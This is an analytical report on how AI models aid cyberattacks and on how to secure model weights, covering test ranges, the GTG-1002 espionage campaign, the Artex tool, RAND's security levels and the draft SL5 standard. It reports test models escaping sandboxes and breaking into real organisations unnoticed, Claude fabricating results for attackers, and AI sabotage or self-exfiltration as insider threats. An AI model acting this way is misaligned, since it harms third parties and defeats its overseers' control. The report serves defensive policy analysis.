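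Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare both reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. Attackers could use this ability to do more with flaws that nobody has bothered to fix. The two companies used it to decide which minor flaws to fix first. Writing a working attack also helps defenders by proving that a suspected flaw is real.

These accounts come from companies that took part in Anthropic's programme, and none compares Mythos Preview with an older model given the same budget, so they are better evidence that the work was useful than that it required Mythos Preview. Its effects also show up outside the programme. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months. Martin also reports that the NCSC's chief executive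 said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

### How far the results carry over to real targets

No catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos on many tests. Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos pointed this out, and it is a fair objection to anyone who predicted immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because the public version had safeguards and attackers may take months to adopt a new tool. The limits of the tests are a better reason for scepticism, since a model that succeeds while nobody is watching may fail once someone can disconnect the machine it is using.

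AISI largely accepted this criticism of its early ranges. It wrote in April that simulated networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models, and that it would build hardened ones with monitoring and live responses to intruders. Zero Energy was hardened but had no live response. Results on it therefore counter the objection that models could defeat only badly protected networks with a way in left for them, but not the objection about active defenders.

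Success in these tests is also stronger evidence than failure. A model that takes over a network can do at least that much under those conditions, but a model that fails may only have run out of tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore weak evidence that a patient attacker could not have used it to succeed there.

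A little evidence also comes from real systems, though nobody planned it as an experiment. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. Some real targets are evidently easier than AISI's hardest range. But such incidents can't show what share of real targets are easier, however many there are, because nobody chose the systems to be typical.

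AISI said that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision to rate the hacking ability of both Astra models "Critical", a threshold in the company's own safety rules. The NCSC responded the same day, saying that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The warning is justified for organisations that keep their systems up to date but have nobody watching the network at night, because the test is close enough to their situation.

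The test is less informative about the theft of model weights. A frontier developer, like Zero Energy's fictional owner, has valuable research to protect, but it can also afford a round-the-clock security team. The test ended when the model gained control of the research systems. A thief would then still have to copy several terabytes out of the network without anyone stopping the transfer, and AISI did not test that.

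## AI-assisted attacks seen in the world

Incident records show whether attackers use the AI abilities that tests have measured, and whom they target. The records come mainly from AI companies that inspect their customers' accounts, agencies that help victims, and regulators that collect breach reports. Each group sees only some of the attacks.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. The company investigated for ten days, closed the accounts it found, and alerted victims and the authorities. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

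The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group broke into 10 to 17 per cent of its targets. It took login details, information about how systems were set up and other sensitive data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams for longer operations.

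Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps from surveying a network to sorting stolen files. People chose the targets and approved each move to a riskier stage, such as first breaking in or removing data. In one of the company's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but published no calculation.

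The share of the work that people do is different from the share of the skill they contribute. Choosing which organisations to spy on takes little time, but a bad choice makes the rest of the operation worthless. The estimate is more useful for judging staffing. If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations, provided nothing else limits it. Ten people could then do the work of 50 to 100. The upper end of that range, a tenfold increase, matches the difference in team size between RAND's OC3 and OC4.

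Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so its operators had to spend time checking its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied mostly on free, standard security-testing software and focused its own programming on connecting those tools to Claude.

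Outsiders can check very little of this. Only Anthropic has the records of how the group used Claude. It named no victims, gave no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own systems. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking groups, describes the attackers more cautiously as "likely" connected to China. The rest of its entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so the entry does not independently confirm the campaign.

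Anthropic had reasons both to play down the case and to exaggerate it. It was admitting that spies had used its product, but it was also advertising the product's capability, and it recommended AI for defence. The low success rate and the invented results make the account more believable, because a company that only wanted to impress customers would have left them out. The campaign probably happened, since Anthropic told affected organisations and the authorities about it. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is much less certain, because nobody else has the data to check it.

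### Models under test that broke into real systems

In 2026, AI models broke into several organisations that nobody had meant to attack. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a zero-day vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment, then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for similar incidents and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It urged other developers to do similar reviews.

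The three break-ins by Anthropic's models happened between April and July 2026 because of mistakes in setting up the test environments, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents. OpenAI's models, by contrast, got out through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic temporarily halted AI training and tightened its security after the break-ins.

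Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed Claude's intrusion. Researchers can rarely count unnoticed break-ins, because usually only the attacker knows about them, but Anthropic had kept records and published what it found. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the true share of unnoticed intrusions could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent. But they show that a model can enter a real organisation's systems without anyone there realising.

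People also contributed less to these incidents than to the 2025 campaign. GTG-1002 selected its victims and approved each important step. OpenAI and Anthropic had set their models a test, but neither company chose the real organisations to attack or approved the break-ins.

### The warning of a "limited window"

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 organisations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months as models around the world improved, and thought defenders had a "limited window" to use AI to fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

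The letter cites no incidents, but recent events gave its warning some support. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, linked the letter to concern about the break-ins by models under test. 吕 (2026), in *百余家科技巨头联名警告：防御AI网络攻击时间窗口有限*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reported that US federal agencies had recently warned of attackers using AI-written scripts to study the industrial controllers that run water-treatment plants and power stations. The agencies described preparation rather than damage, but experts told Yicai that AI was greatly shortening the time attackers need to understand such equipment.

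The forecast is vague because the letter gives neither the length of the window nor the number of attacks that would count as "far more widespread". Many of the companies that signed it sell AI or security products, so they would profit if others spent more on defence. But the leading developers know before anyone else what the next models can do.

### From a state's tool to a free one

Less than three months after the letter, agencies in the United States and the UK reported a wave of AI-assisted attacks. Many of these involved Artex, a free program that directs a group of AI agents through an intrusion and works with whichever AI model its user connects. Its developer released it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. Criminals and other attackers had begun to misuse it by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

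The alert includes some of the few concrete figures on the damage. Attackers using Artex took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, they compromised a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI did not report how many attempts succeeded.

Some of the intrusions went from first targeting to high-level access in under three hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network, took more than five hours. The comparison is rough, because gaining high-level access is only part of taking over a research network, but it suggests that some real victims were easier targets. A three-hour attack can also start and finish overnight, before a small security team is back at work.

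The FBI found that the attackers mostly used Chinese models, which were cheap and had no apparent safeguards against this kind of work. They therefore did not need to steal or even use a frontier model.

Artex's developer withdrew it on 8 October, but other people had already copied it, and it kept spreading. A count relayed in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) found 8,427 installations visible on the internet between June and late November, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The FBI's alert gives a figure of just over 1,600 for early November. Neither number is a good estimate of how many attackers were using the program, because some installations belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and others were hidden inside private networks, where such a count would miss them.

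In September 2025 GTG-1002, a well-funded group probably working for a state, had to build its own system for running AI agents against many targets at once. Within a year, people with little expertise could download a system that did similar work. Anthropic had predicted in its report on the group that the methods would spread and that less experienced groups might soon carry out attacks on that scale.

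### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) dates the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some suffered downtime, and in other cases the attackers gained a foothold in the network that they could use later, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). Artex was reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission, one of the few victims named.

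As Martin reported, the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no abilities beyond those already available. AI agents were faster and more thorough than people without such tools, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. They also produced unusual activity that defenders could easily detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

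But many old weaknesses went unexploited only because no attacker had the time to find them. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI agent can find in minutes.

On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from Artex to AI-driven attacks in general. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reported campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not superhuman AI. An executive order requires the agency to use the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

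The FBI drew on its own investigations and reports from victims, but did not name any victims or culprits or say how many attacks there were. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup's summary notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents, much as GTG-1002's operators did in 2025.

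### Japan's breach reports and the Binance theft

Japan has published more precise numbers than Britain or the United States. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble*. The daily rate rose about eightfold, from fewer than 7 reports to 52.

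The regulator counts every breach by unauthorised access, whether or not anyone recognised AI in it, which makes the increase stronger evidence that something had changed. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how much of the change AI caused. Reports can also rise faster than attacks, since one break-in at a shared supplier may lead many of its customers to report a breach.

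Later in October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported the following month that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that, according to Binance's own investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that no other step required AI.

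If Segal is right, the theft is poor evidence that AI has made attackers more capable, and better evidence for the NCSC's 2025 warning about connecting AI to an organisation's own systems. The FBI's December advice covers the same danger, recommending that internal AI tools that read outside material should not be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval. Counting the Binance theft as an AI-assisted attack would also greatly increase any total of money lost to such attacks, because one theft of this size could exceed all the others combined.

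### What the incident records leave out

Nobody has published a consistent count of AI-assisted attacks over time, so a reported rise has no clear baseline. NCSC (2024) had already described criminals as using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, two years before the agency reported the marked rise. The number of AI-assisted attacks can also grow without any increase in total attacks, if existing attackers start using AI. For example, if a country suffers a constant 1,000 attacks a month and the share involving AI rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises from 50 to 500.

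Britain's NCSC identified AI tools but gave no totals, and the Japanese regulator's totals do not separate out the attacks that used AI. Together, the two sources make it likely that AI contributed to a real increase in attacks, since AI tools became widely available in the same months that breach reports surged. They do not show how much AI contributed.

AI companies can see only the misuse of their own products. Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because the group used Claude through accounts the company controlled. As attackers move to open-weight models, companies could report fewer cases even while the real number grows. Anthropic thought its findings probably reflected how attackers use other leading models too, but records of Claude use alone cannot establish this.

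Investigators are also more likely to recognise clumsy attacks. An agent that sends thousands of rapid requests attracts attention, whereas one that works slowly may look like a person or go unnoticed. The NCSC's finding that AI attacks are noisy therefore applies only to the attacks it detected. Spy agencies that can fund quieter tools are the attackers most likely to be missing from the record and the ones AI developers most need to worry about.

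Free tools make it harder to identify attackers. Martin reported that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so investigators cannot tell from its traces in a network which kind of attacker left them. They need other evidence, such as what the intruder took and where the stolen data or money went. Without that evidence, an agency can report that AI-assisted attacks have increased but cannot attribute them to a particular state.

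### Which NCSC judgements the record supports

The NCSC made most of its relevant forecasts in January 2024 and May 2025, before any of the incidents described here. There is now fairly good evidence for some of those forecasts.

| NCSC judgement | Year | Evidence by December 2026 | How well the record supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume of attacks | 2024, 2025 | "Marked rise" in the UK, surge in Japanese breach reports | Well, though the size of AI's contribution is unknown |
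| AI will heighten the impact of attacks | 2024, 2025 | Data on 67,000 people stolen, some downtime | Partly, because few victims have published their losses |
| Most attackers will use or adapt commercial and open models | 2025 | GTG-1002 used Claude, Artex users mostly used Chinese models | Well |
| Finding and exploiting flaws will be AI's most significant use | 2025 | Agents searched for and exploited known weaknesses | Fairly well |
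| Connecting AI to an organisation's own systems will create new openings | 2025 | Hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft | By one very large case |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | 2025 | People still chose targets and supervised agents | Well for deliberate attacks |

The NCSC took the same view in its 2026 annual review. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judged AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals. The recent cases fit this forecast, since the attackers still wanted money, personal data and secrets. The forecast was also safer than the earlier ones because AI-assisted attacks had already begun to rise.

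The NCSC's 2024 assessment looks too cautious on one point. The NCSC expected that, within two years, AI would give even the most capable states only minimal help with moving through a victim's network. About 20 months later, GTG-1002 used Claude to do this. The NCSC also expected less skilled attackers to get no help with this step. The FBI now reports that Artex lets people with little technical skill run complex intrusions, although that tool appeared about six months after the forecast period ended.

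The NCSC predicted that AI would shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack. These incidents do not yet provide the evidence to test that prediction. The three-hour intrusions in the FBI's alert show how quickly attackers moved once they had picked a target, but not how soon they began to exploit newly disclosed flaws.

The NCSC's judgement about fully automated attacks is the hardest to assess. No agency or company has described a deliberate attack in which AI chose a well-defended victim and completed the operation without human help. But in July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment on their own and got into another company's live systems. The NCSC was forecasting what attackers would develop, so an accident during a test does not strictly prove the forecast wrong, but it does show that the ability existed before 2027. Attackers who keep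 people in charge may therefore do so because they want control over their agents or lack access to the best models.

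## Studies of how weights and development systems should be secured

The practices the NCSC recommends against common AI-assisted attacks would probably not stop a state determined to steal one company's model weights. A few studies describe what would be needed to stop such a state. Most of them, including the 2026 draft standard for SL5 and RAND's study of algorithmic secrets, build on RAND's 2024 report.

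### How RAND judged what each attacker could do

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report. Fourteen worked at frontier developers, eight of them in senior security jobs, and four were independent experts who had once worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

The researchers used these interviews and published literature to list 38 routes, in nine categories, that an attacker could take to a model's weights. They included a route if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for undisclosed cases. In their 2026 study of secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the categories and counted 44 routes.

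| Category | Routes to weights (2024) | Routes to secrets (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Misusing existing credentials, such as passwords | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 5 |
| Gaining difficult access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 |
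| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

Experts then scored how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences and the attacker made a single attempt. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so a score of 5 doesn't mean the attacker would probably get the weights.

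RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the attack route it protects against. On eight of the 38 routes, every attacker up to OC3 scored 1 and only OC4 or OC5 scored higher, so companies need defences against these routes only from SL4 upwards. A company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

Under this rule, AI could also make the 2024 levels out of date. If AI agents allowed a criminal gang to use one of the eight routes, the defence against it would belong at SL3 instead of SL4. A company that met SL3 could then fall below it without changing its defences. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially over time.

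The scores may have been too low even in 2024. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. RAND also assumed that the thief was a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government might seize the weights would be much harder to protect.

### What each level adds

RAND's recommended defences are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have everything listed for SL1 and SL2. The table gives examples of what each level adds.

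| Level | Examples of added defences | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Standard commercial security products, a log of who opened the weights | – |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys for logging in, reviews by outsiders | – |
| SL3 | Central control of all copies, restricted ways of using the weights, an insider-threat programme, elite outside testers | 2 |
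| SL4 | Isolated storage, a hardware limit on outgoing data, encryption while the weights are in use, occasional integrity tests of staff | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very strict limits on who may supply hardware and software | 8 |

The number of layers has grown because each one lowers an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 per cent for two layers, 6 per cent for four and 0.4 per cent for eight. Real layers are rarely that independent, because one well-placed insider may be able to get past several. RAND also pointed out that spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for neglecting another. A forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server would make the other defences irrelevant.

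Some of the 2024 recommendations already seem to allow too much time. At SL2, RAND gave companies 21 days to install security updates on the systems that run their products. By May 2025 the NCSC was reporting that attackers often exploited newly disclosed flaws within days. A company that followed the SL2 recommendation could therefore be exposed for more than two weeks.

### Fewer people and narrower access

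Most employees who use a model need its answers but not its weights. RAND therefore recommended that, from SL3 upwards, even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. This software should be short and simple so that security staff can check all of it.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A rough calculation supports the first group. If one person in 100 secretly works for a foreign state, as Dean assumes for people who knew the leading company's secrets in 2026, a group of 1,000 people with access would almost certainly include at least one spy. A group of 20 would have an 18 per cent chance of including one. If nobody could copy the weights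 without a second person's approval, a theft would need two spies, and the chance of at least two among the 20 would be below 2 per cent.

The rate of one in 100 is a guess, and the true chances could be higher because spy agencies would concentrate on those 20 people. But the calculation shows why RAND recommended approval by several people as well as a shorter list of people.

### Limits on outgoing data

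From SL4 upwards, RAND also recommended hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. If the weights take up *W* bytes and the connection carries at most *R* bytes a second, copying them takes at least

*W* / *R* seconds

Dean expected the weights of the leading model to take up 10 terabytes in April 2027. Copying them would take a year if the connection were limited to about 317 kilobytes a second. That limit would still allow more than 50,000 English words a second, enough to carry the output of about 1,300 copies of the model each writing 40 words a second.

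A company that runs a few hundred copies of the model would hardly notice this limit, but one that runs hundreds of thousands would have to discard or summarise most of the copies' output. This may be why the experts disagreed strongly. Some told RAND that such limits were very useful and need not restrict legitimate work much, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate work. The limit also works less well if the thief will accept a compressed copy, since one a quarter of the size would take three months to transfer.

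### Encryption while the model is running

Companies can easily encrypt weights in storage or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before calculating with them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for weight security, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

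*SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes remaining security gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depend on a separate processor to protect their memory, and commercial products are not meant to withstand physical attacks on the chip. An intruder might also be able to leak data by combining several permitted operations, even if no single operation would leak it.

### Tests by outsiders

RAND expected companies to have outsiders test their defences from SL2 upwards. At SL3 the testers should be an elite team with access to the system's design and code, and should also try to steal the weights as a dishonest employee might. At SL4 the team needs experience with intelligence agencies, because these agencies use different methods from criminals.

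In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner favoured many of the same defences as RAND, such as isolated data centres and new hardware. They differed mainly on timing. RAND generally advised companies to complete one security level before paying for the next, and to work on several at once only if they had to reach a high level within a few years. Aschenbrenner thought companies were already in that position in 2024.

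### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its standard a year later. Its contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), though contributors did not necessarily endorse the whole text. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, so the draft starts with the preparations that take longest.

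In 2024 RAND thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The draft standard avoids this problem by covering models that a company uses only internally. Its main example is a developer close to automating AI research. Such a company might earn more from its best model's research than from selling access to the model. To sell access as well, it would need a separate, less capable model or a solution that the draft does not offer.

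Under the standard, the company's research network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the most valuable models. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only software that has passed tests and carries a digital signature. A physical limit on outgoing data makes stealing the weights impractically slow, even if nobody notices the attempt. Anyone who needs to move more data than the limit allows must take it out on an encrypted storage device.

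The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. They would have no wireless devices, almost no windows, and shielding to stop equipment from leaking information through radio signals. The standard sorts staff into five levels of trust. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they could never be there alone. The company would screen them again every 13 months.

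The standard also covers sabotage, which RAND's 2024 scales left out. Staff would have to hold all outside data in a separate area and check it for material meant to corrupt a model or trick it into harmful behaviour. The draft concedes that even the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. It also classes as insider threats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, but leaves specific defences against them to later versions.

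The draft leaves several fundamental questions open. It does not say how low the limit on outgoing data should be, whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether suitable chips will be available in time. It also leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be safe from the most capable states. If none can, companies may be unable to train a single model across several sites. The company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the Task Force is unsure how much assurance that certificate would provide.

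### Why ideas are harder to contain than a file

Most of these defences do little to protect algorithmic secrets. A connection so slow that leaking 10 terabytes of weights would take a year could leak a one-kilobyte secret in about three milliseconds.

In a July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025. They identified four properties that affect how hard a secret is to protect: how long and complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. The same secret may exist in code, in a presentation and in several people's memories, and each version needs different protection. The most valuable secrets are not always the largest or most complex, so companies cannot count on size to protect them.

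The table of attack routes reflects this difference. The four categories that mostly concern software and passwords account for 15 of the 38 routes to weights but only ten of the 44 routes to secrets. The categories for people, buildings and difficult access have 15 routes to weights and 25 to secrets. These counts depend on how finely the routes were divided, but the researchers also added six that matter specifically for secrets, including former employees and conversations that draw information out of staff.

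The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the routes. These routes depend on the company's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, rather than the attacker's skill. Companies can therefore make cheap improvements. The first two levels for secrets mostly require standard good practice, and the third resembles what defence contractors already do.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which divides secrets among groups of staff so that nobody knows all of them. At level 2, researchers share sensitive work only with those who need it. At level 3, the company formally defines each group and controls its access, and at level 4, encryption separates the groups' data. At level 5, nobody who works in one of the most sensitive groups may work in another. A spy in one group could then steal only part of what the company knows, but researchers would find it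 harder to combine ideas from different fields.

An AI coding assistant that has read all of a company's code may undermine these divisions by revealing one group's work to another. Level 4 therefore rules out coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. Frontier developers can run their own models instead, but they would still need to control what each copy of the assistant can read.

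The highest security levels would also affect employees' private lives. Level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, reports on personal relationships and searches when staff leave work. Level 5 bans remote work on the most important secrets and may require staff to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described what protection against each type of attacker would probably require, but did not recommend that every company adopt such rules. They left companies to decide which secrets justified them.

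### Can any defence stop the most capable states?

The experts who told RAND that nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation had good evidence. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that were badly breached despite investing heavily in security. A model in use also has to exist in readable form somewhere, even if only inside a chip.

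Public evidence cannot settle the dispute between the pessimists and the experts who thought SL3 was enough, because the most relevant operations are secret. The pessimists' examples show that nobody should promise complete security, but strong defences are still useful. Even the top cyber powers can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, so a company that could stop most OC4 operations would force a state to use one of its few OC5 operations or give up.

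The limit on outgoing data also has an advantage over defences that must detect an intruder, because it still works if the intruder has a zero-day, provided the hardware is sound and the data has no other way out. It does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so the company would still need guards, searches and trustworthy staff.

### What strict security would cost researchers

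SL5 would probably slow research, including safety research. Some safety researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out why it behaves as it does. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would require them to do this inside a weight enclave, where staff may not write and run code interactively. To try a new idea, a researcher would first have to get the code tested and signed. Outside researchers would also need an escort at all times unless they had the highest level of clearance.

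The Task Force tried to reduce the damage. Researchers could still experiment quickly on less sensitive models outside the enclaves, and AI systems could write and run experiments there in closed-off environments. This would help with much ordinary research, but less with safety problems that appear only in the most capable models, which are inside the enclaves.

Aschenbrenner's case for accepting slower research is sound if security slows researchers by about 10 per cent, as he supposed, but neither he nor the later studies measured the slowdown. The experts in the 2026 study mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. Experts from intelligence agencies generally thought advanced physical security was essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was necessary or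 good value.

### Who would pay

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not pay for enough security on their own. A company suffers only part of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company would not lose profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that do not.

These reasons apply mainly to the highest levels. Companies already have a commercial interest in protecting their work from criminals and competitors, and the lower levels are fairly cheap. SL4 and SL5 cost much more, and their benefits go mostly to the public.

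Nevo therefore proposed a national "sprint" of two to three years, led by the White House. Government agencies would improve software and hardware, develop ways of vetting staff, and share intelligence on threats. They would first build small secure sites that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, these sites could also hold a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies.

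Nevo's figure is the only cost estimate among these proposals. It is hard to interpret because large AI data centres are expensive even without special security, and Nevo did not say how much of the total was for the extra protection. The total is still far more than the $1 billion that RAND assumed an attacker might spend on one top-priority operation.

To address the worry about slower research, Nevo proposes that the government create the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it yet. Developing better locks, chips and vetting procedures would not slow any company down, and the country could apply them quickly if a model became important enough. This is a good argument for starting early, but it only postpones the dispute, because companies would still have to accept the restrictions once SL5 was required, probably when they were most anxious to stay ahead.

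The timetable is also demanding, because chip designers need years of notice to add security features and secure buildings can take years to build and approve. The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is later than Dean's forecast that the leading company would reach SL5 around December 2027. Its six-month goal is consistent with the doubts in the FAR.Labs poll about reaching SL5 that quickly, because the six months start only after years of preparation.

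### Expert judgement and missing failure rates

None of these studies measured how often the recommended defences fail. RAND's scores are rough averages, and some experts gave ranges or written comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. In the 2026 study, experts answered yes or no when asked if an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack could work, but it doesn't estimate how often the attack would succeed.

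The studies' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same people took part in them. Nevo led RAND's 2024 report, co-wrote the 2026 study and proposed the sprint. At least three of the security specialists RAND thanked in 2024 also contributed to the SL5 standard.

Better data would be hard to collect. There are only a few frontier developers, and a company that has never faced a top-priority attack can look just like one that has defeated several. Researchers can count known break-ins, but not the total number of attempts or undetected thefts.

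Realistic tests would help. Nevo suggested that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using the methods of a hostile state. But even a long run of successful defence would be weaker evidence of security than it seems. If a company stopped all 12 attacks over three years, the true chance of a successful attack could still be as high as 22 per cent. To meet Dean's standard of stopping 95 per cent of attacks, and show it with reasonable confidence, the company would have to stop 59 in a row. At four a year, that would take almost 15 years, and both the attackers and the defences would change in that time.

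AI agents could make some of this testing much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardened network were so cheap that a company could run hundreds like them on a copy of its own network. This would measure how often software defences fail against a particular model, but not how often a spy agency could recruit an employee or tamper with a shipment of chips. Companies still have to rely on expert judgement for those risks.

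## How well the leading companies are protected

RAND's levels describe which attackers a defence should stop, but each company decides which ones to prepare for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published their own rules on this, which they can change.

### How Anthropic's promise has changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models and grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic defined these levels itself, so ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. The company committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

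The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard before first applying it. In October 2024, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied the standard later that month to Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3.

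Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not justify protection against such insiders. One danger was that many people might get help with chemical or biological weapons. They were more likely to get it by tricking a public model into answering than through stolen weights, and few employees were in a position to steal the weights. The other danger was that AI systems doing research inside the company might sabotage it, which would not require a theft.

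This is a reasonable argument about those two dangers, but it does not cover theft by a foreign state that wants a model for hacking or for its own AI research, as Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 described. The policy still has no threshold for hacking ability, even though hacking drove more of the changes in the company's latest risk report than any other subject, according to a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

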